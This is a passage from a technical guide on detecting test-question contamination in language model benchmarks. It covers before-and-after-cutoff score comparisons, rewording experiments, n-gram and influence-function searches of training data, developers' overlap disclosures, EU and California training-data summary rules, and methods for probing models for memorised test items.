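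The inference works better for forecasting, where a model that already knows the outcome is contaminated by definition. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), models were 5 to 26 points more accurate on questions resolved before their cutoffs. The models' ranking on all 208 questions agreed only moderately with their ranking on a clean subset of 94 (rank correlation 0.53).

### Early work on classification tasks

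In an early and careful version of this comparison, *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) tested 12 models of the GPT-3 era on 16 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a text is positive or negative. For each model and dataset, they checked whether the model beat the majority baseline, the score for always giving the most common answer. The dataset was older than the model's training data in 136 of the 192 combinations and newer in the other 56. Models beat the baseline significantly more often on the older datasets.

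The researchers were looking for solved examples of the same task in the training data, whether or not the test items were there too. Their inference is stronger than it would be for facts. Whether a review is favourable doesn't depend on when it was written, so a model has no obvious reason to do worse on newer reviews unless they are harder.

To account for that possibility, Li and Flanigan left out tasks known to be difficult for language models, then looked at how well smaller models did after training on each remaining task. Those scores had no relation to the year of the dataset (R² = 0.001). For factual questions, the closest equivalent is to test a newer model whose training data cover both periods. If that model also does worse on the later questions, they are probably harder or concern events that people wrote less about.

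Even so, Li and Flanigan say the comparison has high recall but low precision, meaning it usually detects contamination but also picks up other things. They also warn that a dataset released after the cutoff can be contaminated. Researchers tested FOMC, a set of statements about monetary policy, on GPT-3 models before releasing it, and OpenAI may have used those requests in later training. Such a leak would make the fall in scores look smaller than it should.

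On newer datasets with no sign of contamination, the models in the study beat the majority baseline significantly in only one of 51 combinations. These models are now very old, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

A tester can also keep the questions fixed and compare models from before and after the questions were published. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried this and abandoned it. In a collection of 12 models and 11 tests, 9 of the tests were published before every model's training cutoff, so any of the models could have seen them. A larger collection of 69 models included some that could not have seen the tests, but they were few, old and weak. The estimated effect on a set of arithmetic problems changed sign depending on how the researchers averaged over the questions. Newer models are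 more likely to have seen a test and are also better at most things, so this comparison can't separate the effect of exposure from general improvement.

### Daily Oracle: a decline that starts before the cutoff

In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) compared models' scores on questions about news from different dates. Their dataset, Daily Oracle, has about 30,000 true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, which GPT-4 wrote from news articles published between January 2020 and September 2024. The table shows three models' average score for each year on the multiple-choice questions, which have four options.

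| Model | Reported cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 76.9% | 77.7% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 70.6% | 70.6% | 66.8% | 56.4% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50.3% | 50.4% | 44.4% | 41.4% | 42.3% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8 points lower on events from 2023 than on events from 2021, although all of these events happened before its cutoff. Dai and colleagues suggest that the training data contained little recent news, and LLMLagBench's results suggest the same for newer models. A tester who compared scores for 2021 and late 2024 would count this gradual decline as part of the drop at the cutoff. Comparing only the few months on either side of the cutoff reduces this error but doesn't remove it, because the training data has the least coverage of the months just before the cutoff.

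Leaked questions are a poor explanation for these results, since the researchers generated the questions for their own study. All the models' scores began to fall faster around September 2021, though that was the reported cutoff of only one of them. This suggests a shared cause, such as a change in the web data that developers use or in the difficulty of the questions.

The decline persisted when Dai and colleagues gave the models news articles. In one experiment, each model received up to five articles published before the day the answer became known. The articles often helped, but scores still fell over time. In another, each model received the article GPT-4 had used to write the question. Most models then answered about 90% correctly, but most still did somewhat worse on later questions. Missing facts can't fully explain this decline, because the answer was in the prompt. The researchers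 attribute it to outdated representations, meaning the models had learned language and associations from an earlier period. They don't rule out that the later articles may also have been harder to read.

The researchers told the models to give a definite answer and counted refusals as wrong, so refusals added to the fall in scores. Mixtral 8x7B's score on true-or-false questions fell from 57.8% in 2020 to 36.3% in 2024, well below the 50% expected from random guessing, because it increasingly refused to answer. If it knew nothing about the 2024 events and guessed whenever it answered, it would have refused about 27% of the questions.

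This also makes it risky to compare score drops between models. Pęzik and colleagues found that smaller models decline to answer less often than larger ones after their cutoffs. On questions with four options, a small model that always guesses will score about 25%, while one that often declines to answer may score close to zero. The second model's score will drop more even if both have equally little knowledge of the answers.

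### Test of Time: two kinds of question from the same papers

In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) asked whether the fall in scores depends on how the questions are written. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted online between May 2023 and June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems from these papers into problems with a single answer and more than five steps of reasoning, and GPT-4.1 removed trivial and duplicate problems. After people checked the rest, 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers remained.

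Eight models answered them without web search. The table gives each model's accuracy after its cutoff minus its accuracy before it, in percentage points.

| Model | Reported cutoff | Physics | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | October 2023 | +1.6 | +2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | July 2024 | +4.4 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | August 2024 | +5.1 | +1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | +5.9 | +3.1 |
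| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | +0.4 | −5.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | +2.5 | +4.1 |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | +4.9 | −3.5 |
| o4-mini | June 2024 | +3.7 | +1.6 |

The 16 changes average +2.19 points (95% interval +0.61 to +3.78). Most of the rise comes from physics, where the average change is +3.6 points, compared with +0.8 in mathematics.

That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 16 changes as independent. All eight models answered the same questions in each subject, so a batch of easy physics papers in 2025 would have raised all eight physics scores. The researchers suggest that the growing number of papers may include more trivial ones. If the cutoff split the 787 physics questions evenly, the standard error of a single model's change would be about 3 points, so most of the individual changes could be due to chance. The results are good evidence that scores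 on these questions did not generally fall after the cutoff, but weaker evidence that they rose.

The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the same sort of material. They removed five meaningful terms from a paper's abstract and asked the model to supply them. On 400 of their papers, the scores of three models fell by 0.7, 1.5 and 2.3 points after the cutoff. On papers from RealMath, an earlier dataset built in the same way, the scores of three other models fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points.

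The drops in score on the 400 papers are small relative to the standard error, which would be about 2 points even if all 2,000 blanks were independent. The RealMath drops are more convincing, although they come from older models (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Models still filled 30% to 49% of the blanks correctly in abstracts published after their cutoffs, so most of their success came from knowing the subject and reading the surrounding text.

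Neither kind of question is quite a closed-book test of facts. A model good enough at mathematics can solve the reasoning problems without having seen the papers, so there was little reason to expect scores to fall after the cutoff. There is more reason to expect a fall on questions about facts a model cannot derive, such as the name of a new chief executive.

### What rewording did to the fall

Zhang, Dev and colleagues also tested rewording on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with known publication dates. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done visibly worse on the problems published after their cutoffs. The researchers had o4-mini rewrite 400 of the problems, changing names, settings and values but not the method of solution. A problem about numbers in an array might become one about weights in a list. Scores on the rewritten problems no longer fell clearly after the cutoffs.

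Their third experiment is the closest to a factual test. They made multiple-choice questions from dated event descriptions in Wikipedia's archive of current events. o4-mini then reworded each question but kept the options and the answer. The table shows the point change in score after the cutoff for each wording, and the difference that rewording made.

| Model | Original wording | New wording | Effect of rewording |
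|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −7.59 | −4.99 | +2.60 |
| GPT-4 | −1.04 | +2.81 | +3.85 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.65 | −0.62 | +2.03 |

All three shifts were in the same direction, which fits the idea that the models did better on earlier events partly because they recognised Wikipedia's wording. But the researchers give neither the number of questions nor an uncertainty interval for these figures. If there were 1,000 questions, half on each side of the cutoff, and rewording switched 15% of the answers between right and wrong, the standard error of each shift would be about 2.4 points, compared with shifts of 2.0 to 3.9 points in the table. The models are also two or more generations old, and GPT-4o mini's score still fell across the cutoff after rewording, by about two thirds as much as before.

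Scores on the Wikipedia questions fell surprisingly little after the cutoff, whereas scores on FutureBench, which has no answer options, fell by 40 points or more. Probably either the Wikipedia questions were easy to guess from their options, or the models knew few of the events from before the cutoff.

Even a firm result would not show that a model had seen the questions. The original questions followed Wikipedia's wording, so a model could recognise that wording after training on the article alone. Zhang, Dev and colleagues count this kind of exposure to source material as contamination, although a closed-book test requires it.

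### Tracing answers back to training documents

To find out why the two kinds of question behaved differently, Zhang, Dev and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document affected a particular answer. The influence of a document z is approximately

−∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Here θ is the model's weights, f is the log probability the model gives the answer, and L is the model's error on the document. G describes how sharply the error curves as the weights change, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. A document has a high score if a little more training on it would make the answer more probable.

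This requires access to the training data, so the researchers used OLMo 2 7B, whose training data is public. They chose 40 papers that the model had definitely trained on and wrote one question of each kind about every paper. They then ranked 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, by their influence on each answer.

| | Fill-in-the-blank | Generated question |
|---|---|---|
| Source paper ranked first | 77.5% (31 of 40) | 17.5% (7 of 40) |
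| Source paper in the top three | 100% (40 of 40) | 25% (10 of 40) |

The gap is large despite the small sample. However, a fill-in-the-blank question reproduces nearly the whole abstract, so the source paper may rank high because it shares so much text with the prompt, and the result doesn't show that the model recalled the missing terms. The source paper still ranked first for 7 of the 40 generated questions, far more than chance would give among 10,000 documents, so training on a paper can affect an answer even when the question looks nothing like the paper.

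### A level score does not show a clean test

The lack of a fall in scores after the cutoff is also weak evidence that a test is clean. *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, compares scores on questions whose sources date from before and after each model's cutoff. Fourteen of the 15 models did as well or better on the later questions, and the paper concludes that contamination is unlikely. But GPT-5.4 had only three later questions, so a single answer changed its score on them by 33 points. The paper acknowledges that such samples are too small.

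A model's score can stay level across the cutoff even if it has memorised some of the earlier problems, because the later ones may be easier. Suppose a model could solve 40% of the earlier problems unaided, but has memorised a random tenth of the set, which raises its score to 46%. If the later problems are slightly easier and it solves 46% of those, the two scores will match, and a larger sample would not reveal the leak. *Test of Time* warns against taking a level score to mean that there was no contamination.

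If a model does as well on factual questions about events after its reported cutoff as on questions about earlier events, the tester should be concerned, because knowledge from before the cutoff can't explain its score on the later events. The training data may run later than the developer reports, a search tool may be on, or the questions may be easy to guess.

### Two wordings on both sides of the cutoff

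A better comparison uses two wordings of each question, the original and a new one, on both sides of the cutoff. Suppose a model gets these scores.

| | Original wording | New wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events before the cutoff | 62% | 58% | 4 points |
| Events after the cutoff | 4% | 4% | 0 points |

The difference in differences is (62 − 58) − (4 − 4) = 4 points. At the cutoff, scores fall by 58 points with the original wording and by 54 with the new wording, so nearly all of the fall occurs with the new wording too. The obvious explanation for those 54 points is that the model lacks the facts. The other 4 points are an advantage that the original wording has only before the cutoff, and leaked questions are one possible cause.

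Sample size also matters. Suppose there are 600 questions on each side of the cutoff. Before the cutoff, the new wording turns 48 right answers into wrong ones and 24 wrong answers into right ones, which lowers the score by 4 points. After the cutoff, it changes 6 answers in each direction, so the score stays the same. The standard error of the 4-point difference is about 1.5 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 7 points. With 100 questions on each side and the same proportions, the interval would run from about −3 to 11.

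Rewording questions can change a model's score for reasons unrelated to leaks. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on several carefully checked versions of each question. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's trivia set, GPT-4o scored 19.8% with the original wording and 17.4% on average across the versions. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, Qwen3 32B fell from 65.2% to 61.3%, while Qwen3 4B rose from 35.7% to 38.6%. Both sets are public, so leaks may explain some of the drops, but not the gains.

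Individual answers vary much more across wordings than average scores do. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the SimpleQA questions correctly in their original wording. It got 49.2% right in at least one wording and only 25.0% right in every wording. If a model gets a question right only in its original wording, a tester therefore can't assume that the question leaked.

Subtracting the scores after the cutoff is supposed to remove these ordinary effects of wording. This relies on an assumption similar to one in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), which compares a model's changes in performance during training between text it trains on and text held back from it. That comparison is valid only if average performance on both would have changed by the same amount had the model not trained on the first text. The factual test likewise assumes that, without leaks, rewording would lower scores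 by as many points before the cutoff as after it.

That assumption is doubtful for post-cutoff facts. Suppose no questions leaked, but slightly awkward new wording makes the model miss 1 in 15 of the facts it would otherwise have recalled. Its score on pre-cutoff facts falls from 62% to about 58%, and its score on post-cutoff facts falls from 4% to 3.7%, which rounds to 4%. This produces the same table without any contamination. The post-cutoff facts can't be used to measure how much the new wording interferes with recall, because the model knows almost none of them.

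To correct for differences in difficulty, testers can use a reference model that knows the facts but can't have seen the questions. Xiao and Cheng used a similar correction on HellaSwag, where a model picks the best ending for a passage. Clean models, which hadn't trained on the test items, scored about 21 points higher on the original items than on reworded ones because rewording had made the items harder. Xiao and Cheng subtracted a clean model's gap from the gap of each model they were checking. Models they knew had trained on the original test items then showed an average excess of 18.7 points, and models trained only on the legitimate training questions showed none.

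The comparison can also miss leaks. When the training data contained a reworded copy of the test, the original wording had no advantage, and the corrected gap was −9.1 points. Comparing the reworded items with newly written ones showed a gap of 33.4 points, which revealed the leak. Spiesberger and colleagues found that when reworded copies of a reasoning test made up only 5% of the fine-tuning data, they raised scores on other problems from the same test as much as exact copies did. The problem is simpler with factual questions. If a leaked question taught a model that BSkyB bought Sky Italia in 2014, the model can probably give the date however the tester words the question. If so, scores on both wordings rise, and the difference in differences stays at zero.

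For a cleaner comparison, the tester in the running example could write two versions of each of the 600 questions about autumn 2026, publish a randomly chosen version of each in June 2027, and keep the other private. Because the choice is random, neither group should be harder on average. A model released in May 2027 can serve as the reference. Its training data may cover many of the facts but can't include the published questions. If it scores 55% on both groups, and a model from 2028 scores 62% on the published versions and 58% on the private ones, awkward wording is unlikely to explain the 4-point gap.

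## Checking questions against training data and developers' disclosures

Comparing scores gives only indirect evidence that questions leaked. If a developer publishes the training text, a tester can search it directly for the questions. Few developers publish it, so for most models the tester has to rely on what the developer discloses about the data.

### Searching for one question

The usual method looks for n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words or tokens) that appear in both the test and the training text. Short sequences match by accident, but a sequence longer than the question cannot match it at all. "What year did BSkyB acquire Sky Italia?" has only seven words, so a search for eight-word sequences would miss even an exact copy.

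Suppose the tester had written a longer version: "In what year did the British broadcaster BSkyB acquire the Italian broadcaster Sky Italia?" The search would then go as follows:

1. A program puts the question and the training text in lower case and removes the punctuation.
2. It cuts the question's 14 words into seven overlapping sequences of eight words. The first is "in what year did the british broadcaster bskyb", and the last is "broadcaster bskyb acquire the italian broadcaster sky italia".
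3. It searches the training text for each sequence and flags the question if any document contains one.
4. After the program has done this for every question, the tester compares the model's score on the unflagged questions with its score on the full set. If the unflagged score is lower, leaks may have raised the full score.

The table shows how the search would treat five texts that might be in the training data.

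| Text in the training data | Flagged? | Actual exposure |
|---|---|---|
| The same question, followed by "2014" | Yes | Question exposure |
| "When did BSkyB buy Sky Italia? 2014" | No | Question exposure |
| "In che anno BSkyB ha acquisito Sky Italia? 2014" | No | Question exposure, in Italian |
| "Regulators let the British broadcaster BSkyB acquire the Italian broadcaster Sky Italia in 2014." | Yes | Fact exposure only |
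| "Following BSkyB's 2014 acquisition of Sky Italia" | No | Fact exposure only |

The search gets three of the five wrong. It misses the paraphrase and the translation, and it flags an ordinary sentence that states the fact.

Such false alarms are common. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) looked at sequences that several tests share with the Pile, the public dataset used to train Pythia. Some were real leaks, such as a statement about normal subgroups from an algebra question. Others were harmless, including the title of a Wikipedia article about swimming at the 1896 Olympics and the name "the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York". The court's name has 11 words, so an eight-word search would flag any question that contained it.

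Some researchers use another model to judge whether two texts have the same meaning, instead of comparing their wording. This can find paraphrases and translations. But for factual questions it probably increases the number of false alarms, because a plain statement of a fact means almost the same as the question with its answer. Someone has to read the matches whichever method the tester uses.

### GPT-3's contamination analysis

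OpenAI ran two such searches for GPT-3 in 2020. The first was meant to remove test material before training. Brown and colleagues looked for 13-word sequences that appeared in both the training text and any of their tests, and cut out each one along with some of the text around it. If this split a document into more than ten pieces, they dropped the whole document. They ignored sequences that matched more than ten documents, since most of these were well-known phrases or legal boilerplate. That exception could also have left in a trivia question that a dozen websites had copied.

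A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. By the time the researchers found it, retraining the model would have cost too much, so they measured the effect of the remaining overlap instead. They withheld their results on several tests, including the Children's Book Test, because almost all of the test text was in the training data.

For the second search, they chose a sequence length between 8 and 13 words for each test, depending on how short its items were. They flagged an item if it shared even one sequence of that length with any training document. The table shows the results for the three closed-book tests and for PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense.

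| Test | Sequence length | Items flagged | Score on all items | Score on flagged items | Score on unflagged items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 11 words | 52 of 3,610 (1%) | 29.9% | 32.7% | 29.8% |
| WebQuestions | 8 words | 428 of 2,032 (21%) | 41.5% | 41.6% | 41.5% |
| TriviaQA | 10 words | 1,390 of 7,993 (17%) | 71.2% | 70.8% | 71.3% |
| PIQA | 8 words | 526 of 1,838 (29%) | 82.3% | 89.9% | 79.3% |

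GPT-3 did about as well on the flagged WebQuestions and TriviaQA items as on the rest, and Natural Questions had too few flagged items to tell. This is some evidence that leaks did not inflate the closed-book scores, but it has weaknesses. The 95% interval for the difference on WebQuestions runs from about −5 to +5 points. The search also put some questions in the wrong group, which would make the two scores more alike:

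- Some flagged questions had probably matched ordinary sentences about the fact.
- The search ignored items of fewer than eight words, and many web queries are that short.
- The researchers searched all of their filtered web crawl, but GPT-3 trained on only 40% of those documents. Some flagged questions may therefore never have been in its training data.

On PIQA, the score was 3 points lower on the unflagged items than on the full set. The gap between flagged and unflagged items is much larger, at 10.6 points, because

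full score − unflagged score = flagged share × (flagged score − unflagged score).

For PIQA, the search flagged 28.6% of the items, and the 10.6-point gap between flagged and unflagged items changed the full score by about 3.0 points (0.286 × 10.6). If the search had flagged only 1% of the items, the same gap would have changed the full score by about 0.1 points. A tester who wants to know whether a model did better on the flagged questions should therefore compare its scores on flagged and unflagged questions directly.

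Brown and colleagues doubted that memorisation explained the PIQA gap. PIQA's test items came out after OpenAI had assembled the training data, and the answers were hidden, though the training data did include some of the web pages used to write the items. A version of GPT-3 that was 25 times smaller, and much less able to memorise, showed a similar gap. They suspected that the items people had copied from web pages were simply easier, but they could not prove this, so they marked the result with an asterisk.

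The reading test DROP shows even more clearly that flagged and unflagged items can differ in difficulty. The search flagged 93% of its questions, and GPT-3 scored 7 points lower on the 638 unflagged questions than on the full set. The matching documents contained only the source passages, so memorised answers could not have caused the difference.

### Current tools for open training data

Some developers still follow the 2020 method closely. *Tmax* (2026), which trains agents to use the command line, checks its training tasks for 13-token overlaps with its tests and cites the GPT-3 paper as a standard protocol.

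A more elaborate tool is decon, from the Allen Institute for AI, the developer of Olmo. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes how the models' developers used a modified version. The tool indexes eight-token sequences from the test questions and looks for them in every training document. When it finds one, it extends the match token by token and scores the overlap. Rare sequences count for more than common ones, and short questions must match more closely than long ones.

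The tool also treats the question and the answer as separate parts, so a document that copies only the question scores lower than one that copies both. This suits factual tests better, because the harm comes from seeing the two together. The tool might still flag the sentence about regulators in the earlier table, which contains the answer and most of the question's distinctive words.

The K2-Horizon developers removed every document that scored 0.85 or higher, which came to 88,625 documents in their main count. About 85% of the matches were with MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two large sets of exam-style questions. The developers scanned for 208 tests but removed matches only for the 18 whose results they report. A tester who uses one of the others therefore cannot assume the training data are free of its questions.

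According to the report, contamination was rare, with matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any dataset. A tester can't work out from that figure how many questions leaked, because a single web page can contain a whole test. To estimate the effect on a score, the tester needs the share of test questions that have a match, as in the GPT-3 table.

*K2-Horizon* acknowledges that the search will not find paraphrased or translated items. *FLUX* (2026), a project on preparing training data, is less careful. Its developers used decon to remove 243 documents from about 62 million and called the rest "contamination-free", although decon had looked only for exact and near-exact copies.

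Synthetic questions make the search even harder. The K2-Horizon training data include question-and-answer pairs generated from web pages, some of them translated into other languages. One of these pairs might include a question about when BSkyB acquired Sky Italia, even if nobody had leaked the test. That would count as question exposure through a close variant under the definition used here. It would probably not bias the score much, because whoever generates such pairs does not choose the facts to match the test, so the test questions would still be a fair sample of similar facts.

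### What a search can establish about a post-cutoff question

Searching the training data for the answer together with the main person or company is more useful than searching for the question's exact wording, because an older corpus is unlikely to contain wording that the tester has just written. Suppose the running example also includes a fully open model, and the tester searches its training data for Maria Keller and the company that appointed her on 14 October.

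| What the search finds | What it means for the question |
|---|---|
| A report from July that she will take over in October | The answer was public before the window, so the question should go |
| A report of her appointment from October | The training data run later than the developer reported |
| An old staff page that lists her as finance director | The model may be able to guess the answer |
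| Nothing | The model did not read her name with the company's in the text searched, but may still guess |

The search can therefore reveal the tester's mistakes, such as using a fact that was public earlier than news reports suggested. It can also help explain why a model answered correctly.

Failing to find a question in the published training data shows that the model never saw it only if those data are complete. The K2-Horizon developers released most of their pretraining data, but they do not redistribute the multilingual part, where a translated question would be. For the later training stages, they provide programs that can regenerate the data, but a new run may produce different text because the original process used a web search service and other companies' language models. Recent facts are also most likely to enter during these later stages. Even for an unusually open model, choosing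 events from after the release date is safer than relying on a search.

### What developers report about overlap

When the training text is secret, only the developer can search it for the test questions. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues checked whether, as of September 2024, developers had published the results of such searches for 30 leading models. They set a low bar and did not judge the quality of each developer's method.

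| What the developer had published | Models |
|---|---|
| The training data, so that anyone can search them | 4, including OLMo and StarCoder 2 |
| An account of the overlap with its tests and how it handled it | 5: GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Palmyra X V3 and Apple Intelligence |
| Neither, or too little detail | 21 |

A year later, the large companies did worse. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure and found that none adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests. OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer were among the 13, and all four had passed the earlier survey with older models. The index may have applied a stricter standard, which could explain some of the change. Eight of the 13 also received no credit for disclosing more basic facts about their training data (its size,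 languages or subject matter), or for giving outsiders access to the data or a way to replicate it.

In 2026, detailed counts for individual tests still come from open projects such as *K2-Horizon* and *FLUX*. These counts are hard to compare because developers choose different sequence lengths and thresholds. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues tried to get developers to adopt a shared method. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but most others did not adopt it.

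A published report can also be wrong. OpenAI said it had found no contamination in a set of programming problems from the website Codeforces. An outside user then found that GPT-4 solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems tested and none of the more recent ones.

An accurate overlap report would not help much with new questions either, because developers check only the tests whose results they publish. To have 600 private questions checked, the tester would have to send them to the developer, and the questions could then end up in training data.

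### The EU's training-data summaries

European law now requires developers to publish some information about their training data. Under the EU's AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the training content, even if the model is free and open-source. The form is set out in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers every stage from pretraining to post-training and asks for:

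- the month in which the provider last collected data for training, and whether the model continues to train on new data after that
- the names of the large public datasets used, with links where possible
- the months in which the provider's own web crawlers collected data
- the most important websites crawled, meaning the top 10% of domain names by amount of content (smaller companies can list fewer)
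- whether the provider trained on users' conversations with its models
- which other AI models produced synthetic training data.

The rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August.

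Providers were slow to comply before enforcement began. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found only five documents that followed or resembled the template (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Anthropic has since published a summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which mentions synthetic data and user feedback.

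The five documents varied widely in quality. The researchers gave the Swiss model family Apertus 93% for transparency and Microsoft's Phi-4 33%. The Phi-4 document answered a question about the model's training sources by stating that Microsoft follows the law on personal information.

A tester could easily miss that the summary for Bielik, a Polish model, covers only part of its training data. The summary describes data from Polish and EU legal and administrative sources, and Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. But Bielik is a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, and the template asks a company that modifies another company's model to describe only the data it added. The tester therefore also needs the summary for the original model, and the researchers found none from Mistral. The latest data date for a modified model is the later of the latest dates for the original data and the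 added data.

### California's disclosure law

California has a similar law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*, it requires developers of generative AI systems available in the state to post summaries of their training datasets on their websites. The summaries must include, among other things, the sources and types of data. A summary could confirm that a developer trained on Wikipedia, for example, but not that the data contained a particular question.

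### Can a test designer use these summaries?

The most useful entry in the EU template is the month of the last data collection. Unlike some reported cutoffs, it covers post-training data too, so the model cannot have been trained on reports of events after that month.

| What the tester wants to know | What the EU summary offers | How far it helps |
|---|---|---|
| When the training data end | Month of the last collection | A good cross-check on the reported cutoff |
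| Whether the model trained on a major source such as Wikipedia | Large datasets and top websites | Usually enough |
| Whether users' prompts became training data | Yes or no | Shows a risk, but not which prompts |
| Whether a particular question was in the data | Nothing | No help |

The template does not require providers to list individual works or pages, and a small quiz website could easily fall outside the top 10% of domains. The European Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders, on request, whether they used content from a website that is not on the list. A tester who has published questions on their own website could ask, but providers do not have to answer.

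The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it doesn't check whether specific content was in the training data. A summary can also be out of date. Providers that continue to train a model have to update its summary every six months, or sooner if the new data would change the summary substantially. A hosted model could therefore be trained on data about events in September while its summary still gave a date in June.

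In the running example, the developer of Model C reports no cutoff, so the tester used the release date of 20 August 2026. If the developer's EU summary gave April 2026 as the last month of data collection, the tester could apply the same three-month margin as for Model B and open the window on 1 August instead of 1 September. This would add a month of events, but the tester would have to trust a statement that outsiders cannot verify, and so would keep the September date.

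A later date than expected would be more informative. If Model B's summary gave June 2026, the tester would know that some of its data were three months newer than its reported March cutoff. A window that opened on 1 July would then have almost no margin, but the September window would still be safe.

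## Probing a model for leaked questions

A tester who cannot search the training data can still look for signs of leaked questions in the model's output. A chat service usually returns only text, but with open weights the tester can also read the probability of every token and turn off the settings that normally end a response.

| Method | What the tester needs | What a positive result is about |
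|---|---|---|
| Completing a question from its first part | Text from any model | One question |
| Letting the model write on after its answer | Text, with control over where it stops | One question |
| Comparing different orders of the questions | Token probabilities | The whole test file |
| Adding examples and measuring confidence (CoDeC) | Token probabilities | The dataset or similar data |
| Membership inference | Token probabilities and, for the strongest versions, many extra models trained for comparison | One text, with low reliability |

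These methods are useful for public tests, and for the tester's own questions once those are public. They are not useful when Models A, B and C first answer the 600 questions, because nobody has published the questions yet.

### Completing a question from its first part

In *Memorization In In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) used a method that needs only text. They cut a dataset item in two at a random point, gave the model the dataset's name and the first piece, and asked it to finish the item exactly as it appears in the dataset. GPT-4 and human reviewers then classified the completions as exact, near-exact or different. In one case, GPT-4 received "How many cubic feet of space does a" and correctly added "gallon of water occupy?"

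The researchers also put up to 200 other completed items in the prompt. In most cases, 25 of them brought out many more memorised items than a zero-shot prompt, which contains none. Some near-exact completions became exact as the prompt included more items. A tester who tries only a zero-shot prompt may therefore miss leaks.

Short factual questions are poorly suited to this test. If the tester cuts the BSkyB question after "acquire", a model could supply "Sky Italia" because its training data included news of the takeover. A correct completion also doesn't show that the training data included the answer to the question. The item about cubic feet comes from TREC, a dataset that labels each question with the type of answer it needs, so a model could have memorised the item without the number that answers it.

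### Letting a base model write on

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses a stricter test, in which no part of the leaked question appears in the prompt. It covers four open base models and 20 public tests, and works as follows:

1. The prompt contains a few demonstrations (five for most tests) and one test question.
2. The researchers turn off everything that would normally stop the model after its answer, so it keeps writing until it reaches a limit, which is 1,024 tokens for most tests.
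3. A program compares each further question that the model writes with the rest of the test set. It ignores the current question and the demonstrations.
4. A question counts as leaked only if the model has written the complete question, all its options or context, and the reference answer together. Only differences in capital letters and spacing are allowed.
5. The leak rate is the number of different leaked questions divided by the size of the test set.

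Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base gave the most striking results. After answering one problem from HumanEval, a programming test, it wrote out the next four in order, with their reference solutions. It also reproduced the misspelling "examble". After one question from OpenBookQA, a school science test, it wrote 15 more, and 14 of them matched the test completely.

| Share of test questions leaked | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
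|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.3% | Under 0.1% | 0.3% | Under 0.1% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 85.4% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.6% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| WinoGrande (pronoun-style puzzles) | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

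TriviaQA is the closest of the 20 to a closed-book test with short answers, and it shows almost no leaks. For ERNIE, fewer than 18 of the 17,944 questions appear to have leaked. A model can therefore have memorised most of one public test and show almost no sign of having memorised another.

WinoGrande's sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, such as "easier" and "harder", and have opposite answers. A model that reads one sentence can write the other without having seen it before, so the WinoGrande figures are not evidence of leaks. MMLU's rate is hard to compare with OpenBookQA's because the limit for MMLU was 256 tokens, which leaves room for only a few more questions.

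### Marking the leaked questions wrong

The researchers then calculated an Anti-Hack score by taking each model's answers from a normal test run and marking every leaked question wrong, while keeping the total number of questions the same.

| Average over the 20 tests | Original score | Leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 |
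| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 |

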